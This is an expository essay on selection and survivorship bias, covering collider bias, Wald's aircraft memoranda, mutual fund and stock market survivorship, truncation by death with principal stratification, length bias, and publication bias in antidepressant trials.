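Hernán and colleagues examined many of the problems that epidemiologists call selection bias, including non-response, volunteering and loss to follow-up, and found a collider in each. They proposed that researchers studying causes should reserve the term for bias from selecting on a common effect, and call bias from a common cause confounding. The distinction is useful in practice because adjusting for a common cause removes bias, while adjusting for a collider can create it.

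However, the claim is too narrow to describe every selection effect. The vaccine surveys got a single average wrong, an error that doesn't require a second variable. The definition from Qiu and colleagues also covers such errors, because it counts any difference in distribution between the included cases and the population as a selection effect.

Causal research has counterexamples too, including one that Hernán himself gave in *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017). Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in younger people and does nothing for older people, and that half the population is young. Its average benefit is 10 points. If 80% of the people in a randomised trial are young, the trial will find a benefit of 16 points. Age affects who takes part, but the drug does not, so participation isn't a common effect of the drug and anything else. The covariance identity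 still applies if X stands for how much each person would benefit, because people with more to gain were more likely to be in the trial. This kind of error occurs only when a drug works better for some people than for others. Unlike selection on a collider, it cannot make a drug that does nothing for anyone look effective.

Mathur and Shpitser discuss another structure, in which a treatment affects an outcome and the outcome affects selection. The diagram is a chain with no collider, yet the estimated effect is biased. The exam example has this form, since revision affects marks and marks determine who is in the study. A defender of the collider account could add luck to the diagram as a second cause of marks, which makes marks a collider. Among the pupils who scored at least 60, those who revised less were indeed luckier. But Mathur and Shpitser regard such changes as ad hoc and prefer rules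 that give the right answer without them.

Price gives an example that involves no causes. We can compare π and *e* digit by digit in binary, assuming that their digits are statistically independent. If we discard every position where both digits are 1, then in the remaining positions, whenever one number has a 1 the other has a 0, although neither number can affect the other. The white mice are a different sort of counterexample, because selection removed a correlation there instead of producing one.

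Much of this is a disagreement about words. Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, describe a concept that is still changing, and *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) proposes a definition that covers both the collider sense and the older one. But Griffith and colleagues emphasise a real difference between the two. When selection only over-represents people who respond well to a treatment, the estimate is still correct for the people in the study. The drug in the example did help the trial's participants by 16 points on average. A collider can make a causal conclusion false even for the people in the data. For example, catching the first disease would not have rid any patient in Berkson's hospital of the second.

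## What can survivors tell us about what was lost?

Berkson's hospital data were misleading, but anyone who doubted them could have examined the rest of the town. Survivorship bias is harder to check because the missing cases no longer exist. The aircraft crashed, the fund closed or the species died out before anyone could record it. Researchers can sometimes still work out what happened to the missing cases. The best-known attempt is by Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied damage to American military aircraft during the Second World War.

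### The legend and the memoranda

In the popular version, officers in 1943 plan to put armour where returning bombers have the most holes. Wald tells them to armour the places without holes, because the aircraft hit there did not come back. The story usually comes with a picture of an aircraft covered in red dots.

The dots in the airplane diagram are invented. Moll explains in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes* that he made the original around 2005 for his talks at web conferences, placing the dots on the outline of what was probably a cargo plane. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traces the usual version to a Wikipedia contributor who redrew it on a different aircraft in 2016. Liu also notes that the dots cover the area around the fuel tanks between the inner engines, which German wartime posters marked as the weak spot of American bombers. Price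 still presents the picture as the damage found on bombers that returned.

The part about the officers has better support, though most of it comes from one man's memory. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where Wald worked, recalled in a 1980 note that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes the note at length. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman first called most of the story "plausible reconstruction", then softened this in a postscript after a colleague pointed him to Wallis's note. But neither Wallis nor Wald describes a confrontation, and there is no good evidence that anyone moved any armour as a result.

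Wald's own account consists of eight technical memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. The memoranda contain almost no advice about what the military should do. Casselman says they contain none, but the last one mentions that results of this kind could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". According to a covering letter to the reprint, analysts had used Wald's methods on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

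### Reconstructing the missing aircraft

Most of the memoranda concern how likely an aircraft is to survive a hit, which is a narrower question than where to put armour. In Wald's first example, 400 aircraft go into combat and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Nobody knows how many hits the 20 lost aircraft took.

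Assume that an aircraft survives each hit with the same probability, q, however many hits it has already taken. Wald then imagines that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which leave a mark but cannot bring anything down. Let b_i be the share of the 400 aircraft that would have come home with i marks. With real bullets, only a fraction q^i of those aircraft survive, so the share that actually returns with i hits is

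a_i = b_i × q^i, and therefore b_i = a_i / q^i.

All the aircraft without hits return, so the shares with one or more marks must add up to 1 − a_0. This gives Wald's equation:

a_1/q + a_2/q² + … + a_n/q^n = 1 − a_0.

Everything in it is known except q. With these numbers it becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20,

and the solution is q = 0.851. Each hit therefore has about a 15% chance of bringing the aircraft down. Dividing the number that returned with i hits by q^i also gives an estimate of how many marks the missing aircraft would have carried.

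| Marks from dummy bullets | Aircraft that returned | Estimated total | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The losses add up to 20, as they should. Many of these aircraft would have gone down before taking all their hits, and Wald's figures imply that about 12 of the 20 fell to the first hit. The returning aircraft averaged 0.27 hits each, while the whole fleet would have averaged 0.37 with dummy bullets. In the covariance identity, the selection gap is negative because aircraft in the path of more bullets were less likely to return.

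### What Wald had to assume

The method needs the number of aircraft lost. The same 380 returning aircraft would give q = 1 if none had been lost and q = 0.61 if 100 had been lost. Wald knew how many had been lost, so his data were censored rather than truncated.

He also had to assume that enemy fire caused every loss. If five of the 20 missing aircraft had suffered engine trouble without being hit, q would rise to 0.88.

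The assumption that every hit is equally dangerous is more doubtful, since damage presumably adds up. Wald showed that if later hits are at least as deadly as earlier ones, 0.851 is a lower limit on the chance of surviving the first hit. At the other extreme, the first four hits could be harmless and the fifth could destroy 20 of the 22 aircraft that took it. This is implausible for a real aircraft, but it fits the record exactly. Wald's later memoranda narrow the range by adding assumptions about how quickly the chance of survival can fall from one hit to the next.

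All of this ignores random error. In another of his examples, 475 of 500 aircraft return and the estimated chance of surviving a hit is again about 0.85, but the 99% confidence interval runs from 0.787 to 0.935. Even if all the assumptions hold, the chance that a hit is fatal could be from 6.5% to 21%.

### Where were the missing holes?

One memorandum does deal with the problem in the legend. In its example, 359 of 400 aircraft return with 202 holes among them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85. Wald takes the chance that a bullet strikes a given part to be that part's share of the aircraft's exposed area. Bayes' rule, applied as it was to the survey of graduates, then gives

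chance of surviving a hit on the part = (share of holes / share of area) × 0.85.

| Part | Share of area | Holes on returning aircraft | Share of holes | Chance that a hit is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

These numbers are also hypothetical, but they show that the rule people usually take from the legend is slightly wrong. The fuel system has the fewest holes, yet it is only about as vulnerable as the aircraft as a whole. The engines have more holes than the fuel system but fewer than expected for their size, which indicates that they are far more vulnerable.

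The expected pattern of hits has to come from a source other than the returning aircraft. If an aircraft had two areas and every hole on the returning aircraft were in one of them, Wald points out, either the enemy never hit the other area or every hit there was fatal. The data from the returning aircraft are consistent with both. He suggests working out where bullets land from how widely the guns scatter their fire, or firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and counting the marks.

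### Funds that closed

Finance researchers often lack a full list of what has closed, so they have to reconstruct one. A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it. Funds that do badly tend to close or merge into others, and a database of current funds then omits their entire history, including the bad years that led to their closure or merger. The funds still open therefore have a higher average return than the full set of funds that savers could have chosen.

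Elton, Gruber and Blake measured the difference in 1996 by taking a list of US funds from the end of 1976 and following each one to 1993 or until it merged. They put the bias at 0.9% a year after adjusting for risk. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) found that the bias depends on the length of the record, rising from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% in samples longer than 15 years. It rises because US funds seem to close after several poor years, so a single bad year is a poor guide to which funds will vanish. A longer sample includes more of the closures and more of the bad years that led to them. A bias of one percentage point a year would overstate a saver's final pot by about a fifth over 20 years.

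The same error occurs when investors test a trading strategy on past prices but include only companies that are still listed. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) examines this problem in an index of smaller Indian companies. The same problem affects tests of language models as stock-pickers that include only surviving firms.

### Can closures create the appearance of skill?

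Savers also want to know whether a fund that did well last year will do well again. Imagine 100 steady funds that always return 0%, and 100 risky funds that gain or lose 10% each year on the toss of a coin. Any fund that loses 10% closes. After two years, all the steady funds are still open, along with 25 risky ones that gained 10% both times. In a database of survivors, every winner from the first year wins again in the second, even though no manager has any skill.

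*Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that differences in volatility could produce this kind of false persistence. In some of its numerical examples, the effect was large enough to explain the evidence that past performance predicted future performance.

A different rule for closing funds produces the opposite result. If funds close only after losing money two years running, about 25 of 100 risky funds close. Half of the first year's winners win again, but all the surviving first-year losers win in the second year, because those that lost again have closed. Good performance therefore appears to follow bad among the survivors. Survival is a collider here because both years' returns affect it.

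Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated funds resembling the US industry. When survival depended on several years' results, performance falsely appeared to reverse, even though some funds were more volatile than others. When survival depended on one year's results, performance falsely appeared to persist, but never as strongly as recent studies of real funds had reported. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, restricting the data to survivors likewise weakened the evidence for persistence.

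Researchers can also test for the effect that Brown and colleagues described. Brown and colleagues had divided funds into only two groups, winners and losers. *J Shape of Performance Persistence* considers what happens with more groups. Volatile funds crowd both ends of the first year's ranking, and the ones that survive the next year must have avoided a large loss. If volatility and closures fully explain the apparent persistence, the worst group of survivors should later do better than the middle groups, giving a graph shaped like a J. If the persistence is real, later returns should rise steadily from the worst group to the best.

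So survivorship makes US funds look better on average than they were, but it probably does not explain why some kept doing better than others. (That need not mean their managers were skilful. High fees, for example, can hold a fund back every year.)

### Is the US stock market itself a survivor?

A database that includes every American fund and company that ever closed could still overstate how well shares perform, if the American market as a whole was lucky. Investors in St Petersburg before 1917 and in Shanghai before 1949 also had stock markets, and they lost nearly everything. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, argued that researchers who use long records of returns implicitly assume that the market survived, and that this could explain part of the high return on American shares.

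In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), Jorion and Goetzmann compared share prices in 39 markets, including some that had closed for a time or disappeared. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, so they understate what investors earned in every country. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, who included dividends in *Triumph of the Optimists* (2002), found that shares had beaten inflation over the twentieth century in all 16 countries they covered, and that the United States was above average but not first.

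The main objection to the survival argument, made by Li and Xu in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (2002), is that a large bias would require markets to fail much more often than they have. As a rough illustration, suppose shares return 7% a year in markets that survive, and investors lose everything in markets that fail. For the true average to be only 4%, about 2.8% of markets would have to fail each year, and only 6% would last a century. If the true average were 6.5%, about 0.5% would fail each year and 63% would last a century, which is much easier to believe.

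This is a good argument against attributing most of the American stock return to the risk of total collapse, but it doesn't show that the American record is a fair guide to the future, because a market can survive and still do badly for decades. Economists have studied the United States so closely partly because it became rich and has good records, which is a stricter filter than survival. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty tried to avoid that filter in *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2022) by using data from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. They estimated a 12% chance that a diversified investor would lose money after inflation over 30 years. That figure is probably more useful to someone saving for retirement than the American average.

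### The push of the past

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross also found that a surviving market tends to have higher returns near the beginning of its record than near the end. Biologists call a similar effect the "push of the past". Groups of related species that survive today tend to have grown unusually fast at first, even if the underlying rates never changed.

To see why, suppose eight groups start with one species each. In each period, every species either splits into two or dies out, with equal probability. In a typical run, four groups die out in the first period and the other four grow to two species each. In the second period, one of the remaining groups dies out, two still have two species, and one grows to four. The total is eight species at every stage. But a biologist who can see only the three surviving groups will find that they doubled in the first period and grew by a third in the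 second, which looks like a burst of evolution followed by a slowdown.

In the standard model, a species can split or die out at any time, at constant rates λ and μ respectively. If λ is greater than μ, a group that begins with one species has a probability of 1 − μ/λ of never dying out. With 0.5 splits and 0.45 extinctions per species every million years, that probability is 10%, and the expected growth rate is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 per species every million years.

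In the lucky 10% of groups that last, the first species cannot die out while it is alone, because the group would end with it. Two species have a 19% chance of founding a group that lasts, compared with 10% for one, so the first species splits 1.9 times as often in lasting groups as in groups generally. With no extinctions at this stage, the initial growth rate of lasting groups is 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95, or 19 times the normal rate. As a group grows, a few extinctions become less likely to wipe it out, so its survival is weaker evidence of good luck from then on. The growth rate falls to about 0.10 at ten species and is almost back to 0.05 at fifty.

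Budd and Mann argue in *History Is Written by the Victors* (2018) that biologists should account for this effect before looking for special causes of rapid early evolution, including the bursts that follow mass extinctions. But a group that moves into an empty habitat might really diversify quickly and then slow down as the habitat fills, and its living members could show much the same pattern. Extinct groups in the fossil record can help separate the two explanations, because they should show no early burst if the rates were constant.

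## What if a thing must exist before it can be measured?

The aircraft that Wald never saw had each taken some number of hits, and the funds that closed had each earned some return, even if nobody recorded it. But if a patient dies one year after treatment, their quality of life at two years does not exist, so a researcher cannot recover it.

### Unrecorded values and undefined outcomes

In *Principal Stratification Designs to Estimate Input Data Missing Due to Death*, Frangakis, Rubin and colleagues consider injured patients who die before anyone can ask how disabled they were before the injury. Each had some level of disability, so the value exists but wasn't recorded. An old medical file might contain it, or a statistician could estimate it from similar patients. Their quality of life a year after the injury, however, is an undefined outcome, meaning a measurement with no value because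 the thing to be measured does not exist.

Death is only one cause of undefined outcomes. *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* notes that someone who dies in hospital has no time to discharge. But a pupil who drops out also has no final exam mark, and a person without a job has no wage. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of a patient in a foot ulcer study who loses the leg.

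Researchers sometimes treat a measurement that could not exist as if it were merely missing. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) recalls consulting in the early 1990s on a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. The main outcome was breathing capacity after two years, but many patients died before then, and the project team was trying to handle their measurements as missing data. The usual methods for missing data predict each absent value from similar patients. Here they would have predicted how well the dead patients would be breathing if they had survived, even though ALS typically kills by making breathing fail.

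Another option is to give death a score, usually zero. The FDA guidance accepts this for some outcomes, such as physical functioning, where a dead patient cannot function. For quality of life, the score amounts to a judgement about how bad life must be before death is preferable. Rubin points out that a weak 90-year-old and an Olympic athlete might judge this very differently.

### Truncation by death

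Suppose 60 of 100 patients survive a year without treatment, with a quality of life of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. With treatment, the same 60 survive with the same quality of life, and 20 frail patients who would have died survive with a quality of life of 40.

| Patients | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 robust patients | 80 | 80 |
| 20 frail patients | dead | 40 |
| 20 others | dead | dead |
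| Average among survivors | 80 | 70 |

The survivors' average falls from 80 to 70, because the 20 people saved by the treatment score 40 and the other 60 survivors score 80, and (60 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 80 = 70. Anyone who looked only at survivors would conclude that the treatment makes life worse, although it harmed nobody and saved 20 people.

Statisticians call this problem truncation by death, although the data are not truncated in the usual sense, because researchers running a trial know who died. The problem also differs from censoring. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) explains that a censored outcome exists but nobody recorded it, whereas death leaves the outcome undefined.

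As in the imagined HIV trial, randomisation does not prevent the error, because the treatment affects who is left at the end. In *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework*, Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) show that survivors' average quality of life can differ between the treated and untreated groups even when the treatment does not change it for anyone who would have survived without treatment.

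The covariance identity cannot give the error for all 100 patients, because it needs a population average and some patients have no value to average. If death is scored as v, everyone has a value, and the average is 48 + 0.4v without treatment and 56 + 0.2v with it. The treatment is then better by 8 − 0.2v, so it comes out ahead only if v is below 40. Since 40 is the quality of life of the patients it saved, the result depends only on whether the analyst already believed their lives were better than death.

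### Comparing people who would survive either way

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different comparison in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). Let S(1) be 1 if a patient would survive with treatment and 0 if not, and let S(0) be the same without treatment. Patients fall into four types according to these two values. Rubin illustrates the types with invented figures on a quality-of-life scale.

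| Type of patient | Share | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survives only with treatment | 40% | 600 | undefined |
| Survives only without treatment | 20% | undefined | 800 |
| Dies either way | 20% | undefined | undefined |

Only the people in the first row, the always-survivors, have a quality of life under both conditions. If Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's quality of life with and without treatment, the survivor average causal effect is

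E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1],

the average difference that treatment makes to always-survivors. In Rubin's example it is a gain of 200. The survivors in a trial would average 700 with treatment and 750 without it, so a simple comparison would show a loss of 50.

This comparison is fair because both sides include the same people. Like age or sex at the start of the trial, a patient's type does not depend on which treatment the patient receives.

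### What a trial can reveal about always-survivors

Researchers see only one of S(1) and S(0) for each patient, so they need assumptions to estimate the effect. The most common is monotonicity, which here means that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains that, under monotonicity, untreated survivors must all be always-survivors, while treated survivors are a mixture of always-survivors and people whom the treatment saved.

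In the example with 100 patients, 60 of the 80 treated survivors would then be always-survivors, but the trial does not show which 60. If they are the 60 with the best quality of life, they average 80 and the treatment did not change their average. If they include all 20 people at 40, they average 67 and the treatment lowered their average by 13 points. In that case, it saved 20 people whose quality of life is 80 but made 20 others much worse off. The average effect on the always-survivors must therefore lie between −13 and 0.

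Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, derived bounds of this kind. They also considered assuming that always-survivors do at least as well on average as the other survivors in the same group. In the example, the always-survivors' average with treatment would then be at least 70, so the loss could be at most ten points. Without either assumption, as few as 40 of the 100 patients might be always-survivors, and the loss could be as large as 20 points.

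Economists use the same approach for wages. A training programme that helps weaker candidates find jobs may lower the average wage of people in work without cutting anyone's pay. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) describes how Lee (2009) bounded the wage effect of Job Corps, a US training programme, for people who would have had a job with or without it.

Bounds are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. In Rubin's example, treatment kills some patients, which violates monotonicity. An analyst who assumed monotonicity would put the effect between −150 and 0, but the true effect is +200. Without that assumption, the range is −200 to 200, which includes the true effect but is almost useless.

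Rubin's preferred remedy is to record, before treatment, traits that predict both survival and the outcome. If the trial had recorded frailty, its analysts could have compared robust patients with robust patients and found an average of 80 in both groups. Real traits seldom separate the types this clearly, so analysts often add an assumption called principal ignorability. Under this assumption, among treated survivors with the same recorded traits, always-survivors do as well on average as the people whom treatment saved. A similar condition applies to untreated survivors. Without a record of frailty, analysts who made this assumption would estimate an average of 70 for the always-survivors and again find the false loss of ten points.

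### What if nobody can identify the always-survivors?

Even a huge trial can't identify which patients are always-survivors. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that randomisation reveals the survival rate in each group but not how many people would survive whichever group they were in. A doctor therefore cannot tell whether a particular patient belongs to the group the estimate describes. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, add that always-survivors are often healthier than other patients, so advice based on them may expose the rest to a useless or harmful treatment.

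The group also changes over time. Some people who would survive one year on either treatment would not survive five, so *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that estimates at different dates may describe different people.

In *The roles of estimands and assumptions in causal inference*, Lu and Ding defend the approach in the closely related case of patients who would stick to either treatment. They agree that assumptions such as principal ignorability are strong and untestable, but argue that a question can be worth asking even if it is hard to answer. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions to see how much the answer changes. This is a good defence for a scientist who wants to know whether a drug damages quality of life, but it is less useful to a doctor choosing a treatment, who also needs the survival rates. In the example with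 100 patients, the effect on always-survivors is zero, which leaves out the 20 lives saved.

Zhao and colleagues propose comparing each patient over the time they would be alive whichever treatment they received. For someone who would live six months on one drug and 12 on the other, they compare the first six months and describe the remaining six separately. This includes every patient, but it still requires assumptions about how long each would have lived on the other drug. Another approach is to imagine splitting a drug into two parts, one that affects survival and one that affects quality of life directly, and to estimate the effect of the second. If such parts existed, a future trial could test them separately.

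Zhao and colleagues applied these methods to a trial of two chemotherapies in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. Men given docetaxel survived longer than those given mitoxantrone, but had more nausea and other serious side effects. Positive numbers in the table favour docetaxel, and five points is a common threshold for a clinically meaningful difference.

| Comparison of changes in quality of life | Estimate | 95% interval |
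|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors, at one year | 6.0 | −4.4 to 10.4 |
| All men, at the last visit they would reach on either drug | 4.3 | −3.2 to 9.1 |
| All men, average over the visits they would reach on either drug | 1.5 | −2.4 to 3.6 |
| All men, average effect of the part that acts directly on quality of life | −0.7 | −3.2 to 1.4 |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that either drug was better for quality of life. But the best estimate ranges from a benefit large enough to matter to a slight harm, depending on which question the analyst chose.

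### Late entry

Survival time is a different kind of outcome, because everyone who dies has one. The trouble is that people may have to live long enough to get into the data. The hypothetical patients who had to reach a genomic test before joining a study were one example. (Observers have to exist before they can collect any data too, which raises problems of its own.)

*Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical registry of heart transplants. Three years after the transplants, researchers start a new study to collect more details about the donors and recipients. Recipients who died in those three years are absent from the study.

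If the risk of death is constant and recipients live for ten years on average after the operation, those who survive the first three years will live for another ten on average. A study that enrols only these survivors but counts from the operation would put average survival at 13 years, including three years in which no participant could have died. The simplest correction is to count survival from enrolment or, more generally, to compare each participant only with people who had also survived to the point at which that participant enrolled.

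That correction cannot recover what happened before enrolment. Suppose half of the patients with a poorly matched heart die within three years, compared with 10% of those with a good match, and everyone who survives those three years does equally well afterwards. Among the people enrolled, a good match would appear to make no difference.

Zilberstein and colleagues fill this gap by taking the underlying death rate from an outside source, the full registry, and assuming that each risk factor multiplies that rate by the same amount at all times. This assumption is false in the matching example. They tested the method on simulated survival times based on four medical datasets. As late entry and similar filters removed more patients, the standard method's errors grew quickly, while the corrected method stayed close to the truth when its model was right.

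They also show how wrong an estimate can be without the outside death rate. Suppose a dataset includes only people who died within a year, with their deaths spread evenly over that year. The same data could come from a population in which 1% died that year or one in which 99% did.

### Length bias

A snapshot includes only what exists at that moment, so things that last longer are more likely to be in it. Suppose a hospital ward admits two patients every day, one who stays for one day and one who stays for nine. The average stay is five days. But on any day the ward holds one short-stay patient and nine long-stay patients, who arrived on nine different days. A researcher who visits once and follows all ten patients until they go home will find that 90% are long-stay and that the average stay for the group is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 days.

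This is length bias, and the covariance identity gives its size. If X is the length of a stay and the chance of inclusion is cX for some constant c, then the covariance between X and S is c × Var(X), where Var(X) is the variance of X, its average squared distance from the mean. The fraction included is c × E[X], so

selection gap = Var(X) / E[X].

Every stay on the ward is four days away from the average of five, so the variance is 16 and the gap is 16 / 5 = 3.2 days. If every patient stayed the same length of time, there would be no gap.

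Suppose the researcher records how many days each patient has been there so far, counting today, instead of waiting for them to leave. The average is 4.6 days, which is close to the true average of five only because two errors nearly cancel. The snapshot contains too many long stays, which raises the average, but most of them are recorded before they are over, which lowers it.

Occasional cancer screening finds mostly slow-growing tumours, because they may be detectable for years before they cause symptoms, while fast-growing ones may be detectable for only a few months. Patients whose cancer was found by screening may therefore live longer than other cancer patients even if early detection did not help them.

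A manager who wants to know who is occupying the beds can use the snapshot's 90% as it is. A researcher who wants to learn about admissions can instead give each patient a weight of one divided by the length of the stay. Together, the nine long-stay patients then count as much as the one short-stay patient, and the average is five days again. This works only if every kind of stay had some chance of being in the snapshot. A midnight count misses everyone who arrives in the morning and leaves by the evening, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

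## What happens when filters act at several levels?

The midnight count on the ward is a single filter, but most data pass through several. Filters can act in sequence on the same cases, as when researchers run a trial, a journal publishes it and other researchers cite it. They can also act on nested units, both on groups and on the members of those groups. For example, a journal may reject one whole study, while researchers publish another but leave out some of its results. Filters on the text that trains AI models also act at several levels, from single sentences to whole websites. The unit on which a filter acts is its level of selection.

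### Filters in sequence

A case reaches the end of a sequence only if it passes every stage, so its chance of inclusion is the product of its chances at each stage. Several weak filters can therefore have the same effect as one strong filter. Suppose half of all studies have positive results, and positive studies have an 80% chance of passing each of three stages while negative ones have a 40% chance. The ratio of positive to negative studies doubles at each stage, from 1:1 at the start to 8:1 after the third, so 89% of the studies that remain are positive.

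The total selection gap is the sum of the gaps at each stage. In this example, the gaps are 17 points at the first stage, 13 at the second and nine at the third, for a total of 39. The covariance identity gives the gap at each stage, as long as the calculation includes only the cases that reached that stage.

### What happened to 105 antidepressant trials?

Researchers can rarely measure each stage for real studies, because nobody has a list of all the studies that began. Antidepressants are an exception. A company that wants FDA approval for a drug must register in advance every trial it intends to use, so the FDA has the results even if no journal publishes them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) used these records to follow 105 trials. In the table, "negative" includes trials whose results the FDA found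 questionable.

| Stage | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, by the FDA's verdict | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| Published trials, by the FDA's verdict | 52 | 25 | 68% |
| Published trials, by the results in the article | 62 | 15 | 81% |
| Published trials, after counting spin in the abstract as positive | 67 | 10 | 87% |

Publication was the first filter. All but one of the positive trials reached a journal, compared with fewer than half of the negative ones.

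The second filter was outcome reporting, which acts on the outcomes within a trial. A trial usually measures several outcomes, one of which is named in advance as primary. In ten of the 25 published negative trials, the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one that had come out better. A reader with only the article could not have known that these ten trials had failed on their original primary outcomes.

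Next came spin, which means presenting a non-significant result as though it favoured the treatment. Five abstracts concluded that the drug worked despite a non-significant result on the primary outcome. Five more contained milder spin, such as a remark that the drug did numerically better than placebo, and one article without an abstract mentioned a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. That left four of the 77 published trials plainly reporting no advantage over placebo.

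Citations then made the negative trials harder to find. Positive trials had an average of 92 citations and negative ones 32. If those averages apply to the 62 trials that looked positive and the 15 that did not, the 62 received about 92% of all citations. A doctor who found trials by following reference lists would rarely come across the other 15.

These filters do not all affect the same readers. Readers who ignore the abstracts and combine the numbers from every published article avoid spin, and a thorough search removes most of the effect of citations. Neither method recovers trials that nobody published or outcomes that nobody reported. De Vries and colleagues still describe antidepressants as effective, but the published record makes them look better than the full set of trials does.

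Psychotherapy research has similar problems, so drug companies' financial motive to hide failures can't be the whole explanation. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 remained unpublished, and these had found much smaller effects than the published ones. In a separate set of 142 papers, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) classed 49 as negative, but only 12 of the abstracts concluded that the therapy was no better than the control condition.

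One filter on drug trials, the failure to publish negative results, seems to have weakened. Some negative antidepressant trials that finished before 2004 remained unpublished, but all 25 trials that finished later were published, including nine negative ones. Leading medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, and US law did so for most drug trials from 2007. But published trials can still be reported inaccurately. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) counted a trial as transparent only if it was published and its published conclusion agreed with the FDA's. Among trials of newer antidepressants, all 15 positive ones met this standard, but only seven of the 15 negative ones did.

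### How large is publication bias today?

For trials in general, *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* cites an estimate that only 53% of completed trials are published, and that trials with positive results are 2.69 times as likely to be published. Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA's files, so researchers have to infer the bias from the published results.

*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent attempt to measure publication bias, and reanalyses more than 68,000 meta-analyses. The method uses two kinds of evidence, a shortage of non-significant results and a tendency for small studies to report larger effects than big ones. The second pattern is expected if journals prefer significant results, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance.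 The table gives effects in standard deviations. The probabilities assume that each effect had a 50% chance of existing before anyone looked at the data.

| Field | Median effect, uncorrected | Median effect, corrected | Median probability that there is an effect, uncorrected | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.24 | 0.13 | 38% | 30% |
| Environmental sciences | 0.62 | 0.43 | 99.8% | 71% |
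| Psychology | 0.37 | 0.26 | 98.9% | 56% |
| Economics | 0.20 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 30% |

Bartoš and colleagues conclude that economics has the most bias and medicine the least. That ranking fits the probabilities better than the effect sizes, because the median effect in medicine still falls by nearly half. The medical meta-analyses average about nine estimates each, compared with 280 in economics, so they seldom provided strong evidence in the first place.

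These corrections could be wrong. Small studies may report larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as having sicker patients. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) reports simulations in which detecting bias was practically impossible with fewer than 100 studies, and most meta-analyses include fewer. The pattern across thousands of meta-analyses is therefore better evidence than the correction to any one of them.

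Registered Reports allow a more direct comparison. In this format, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

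It is also hard to tell at which level the filter acts. In *The significance gap*, Žanko and Culina examined 26,547 results from 359 ecology studies. Only 49.7% of the results were significant, but 98.9% of the studies had at least one significant result. They suggest that a study needs one significant result to get published and can then report null results freely. However, the typical study had 30 results. They calculate that if half of all results are significant and results are independent, 99.0% of studies would have at least one significant result by chance alone. They add that researchers may run so many analyses because they need a significant result. That is plausible, but the 98.9% figure is not evidence for it.

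### Splitting the covariance

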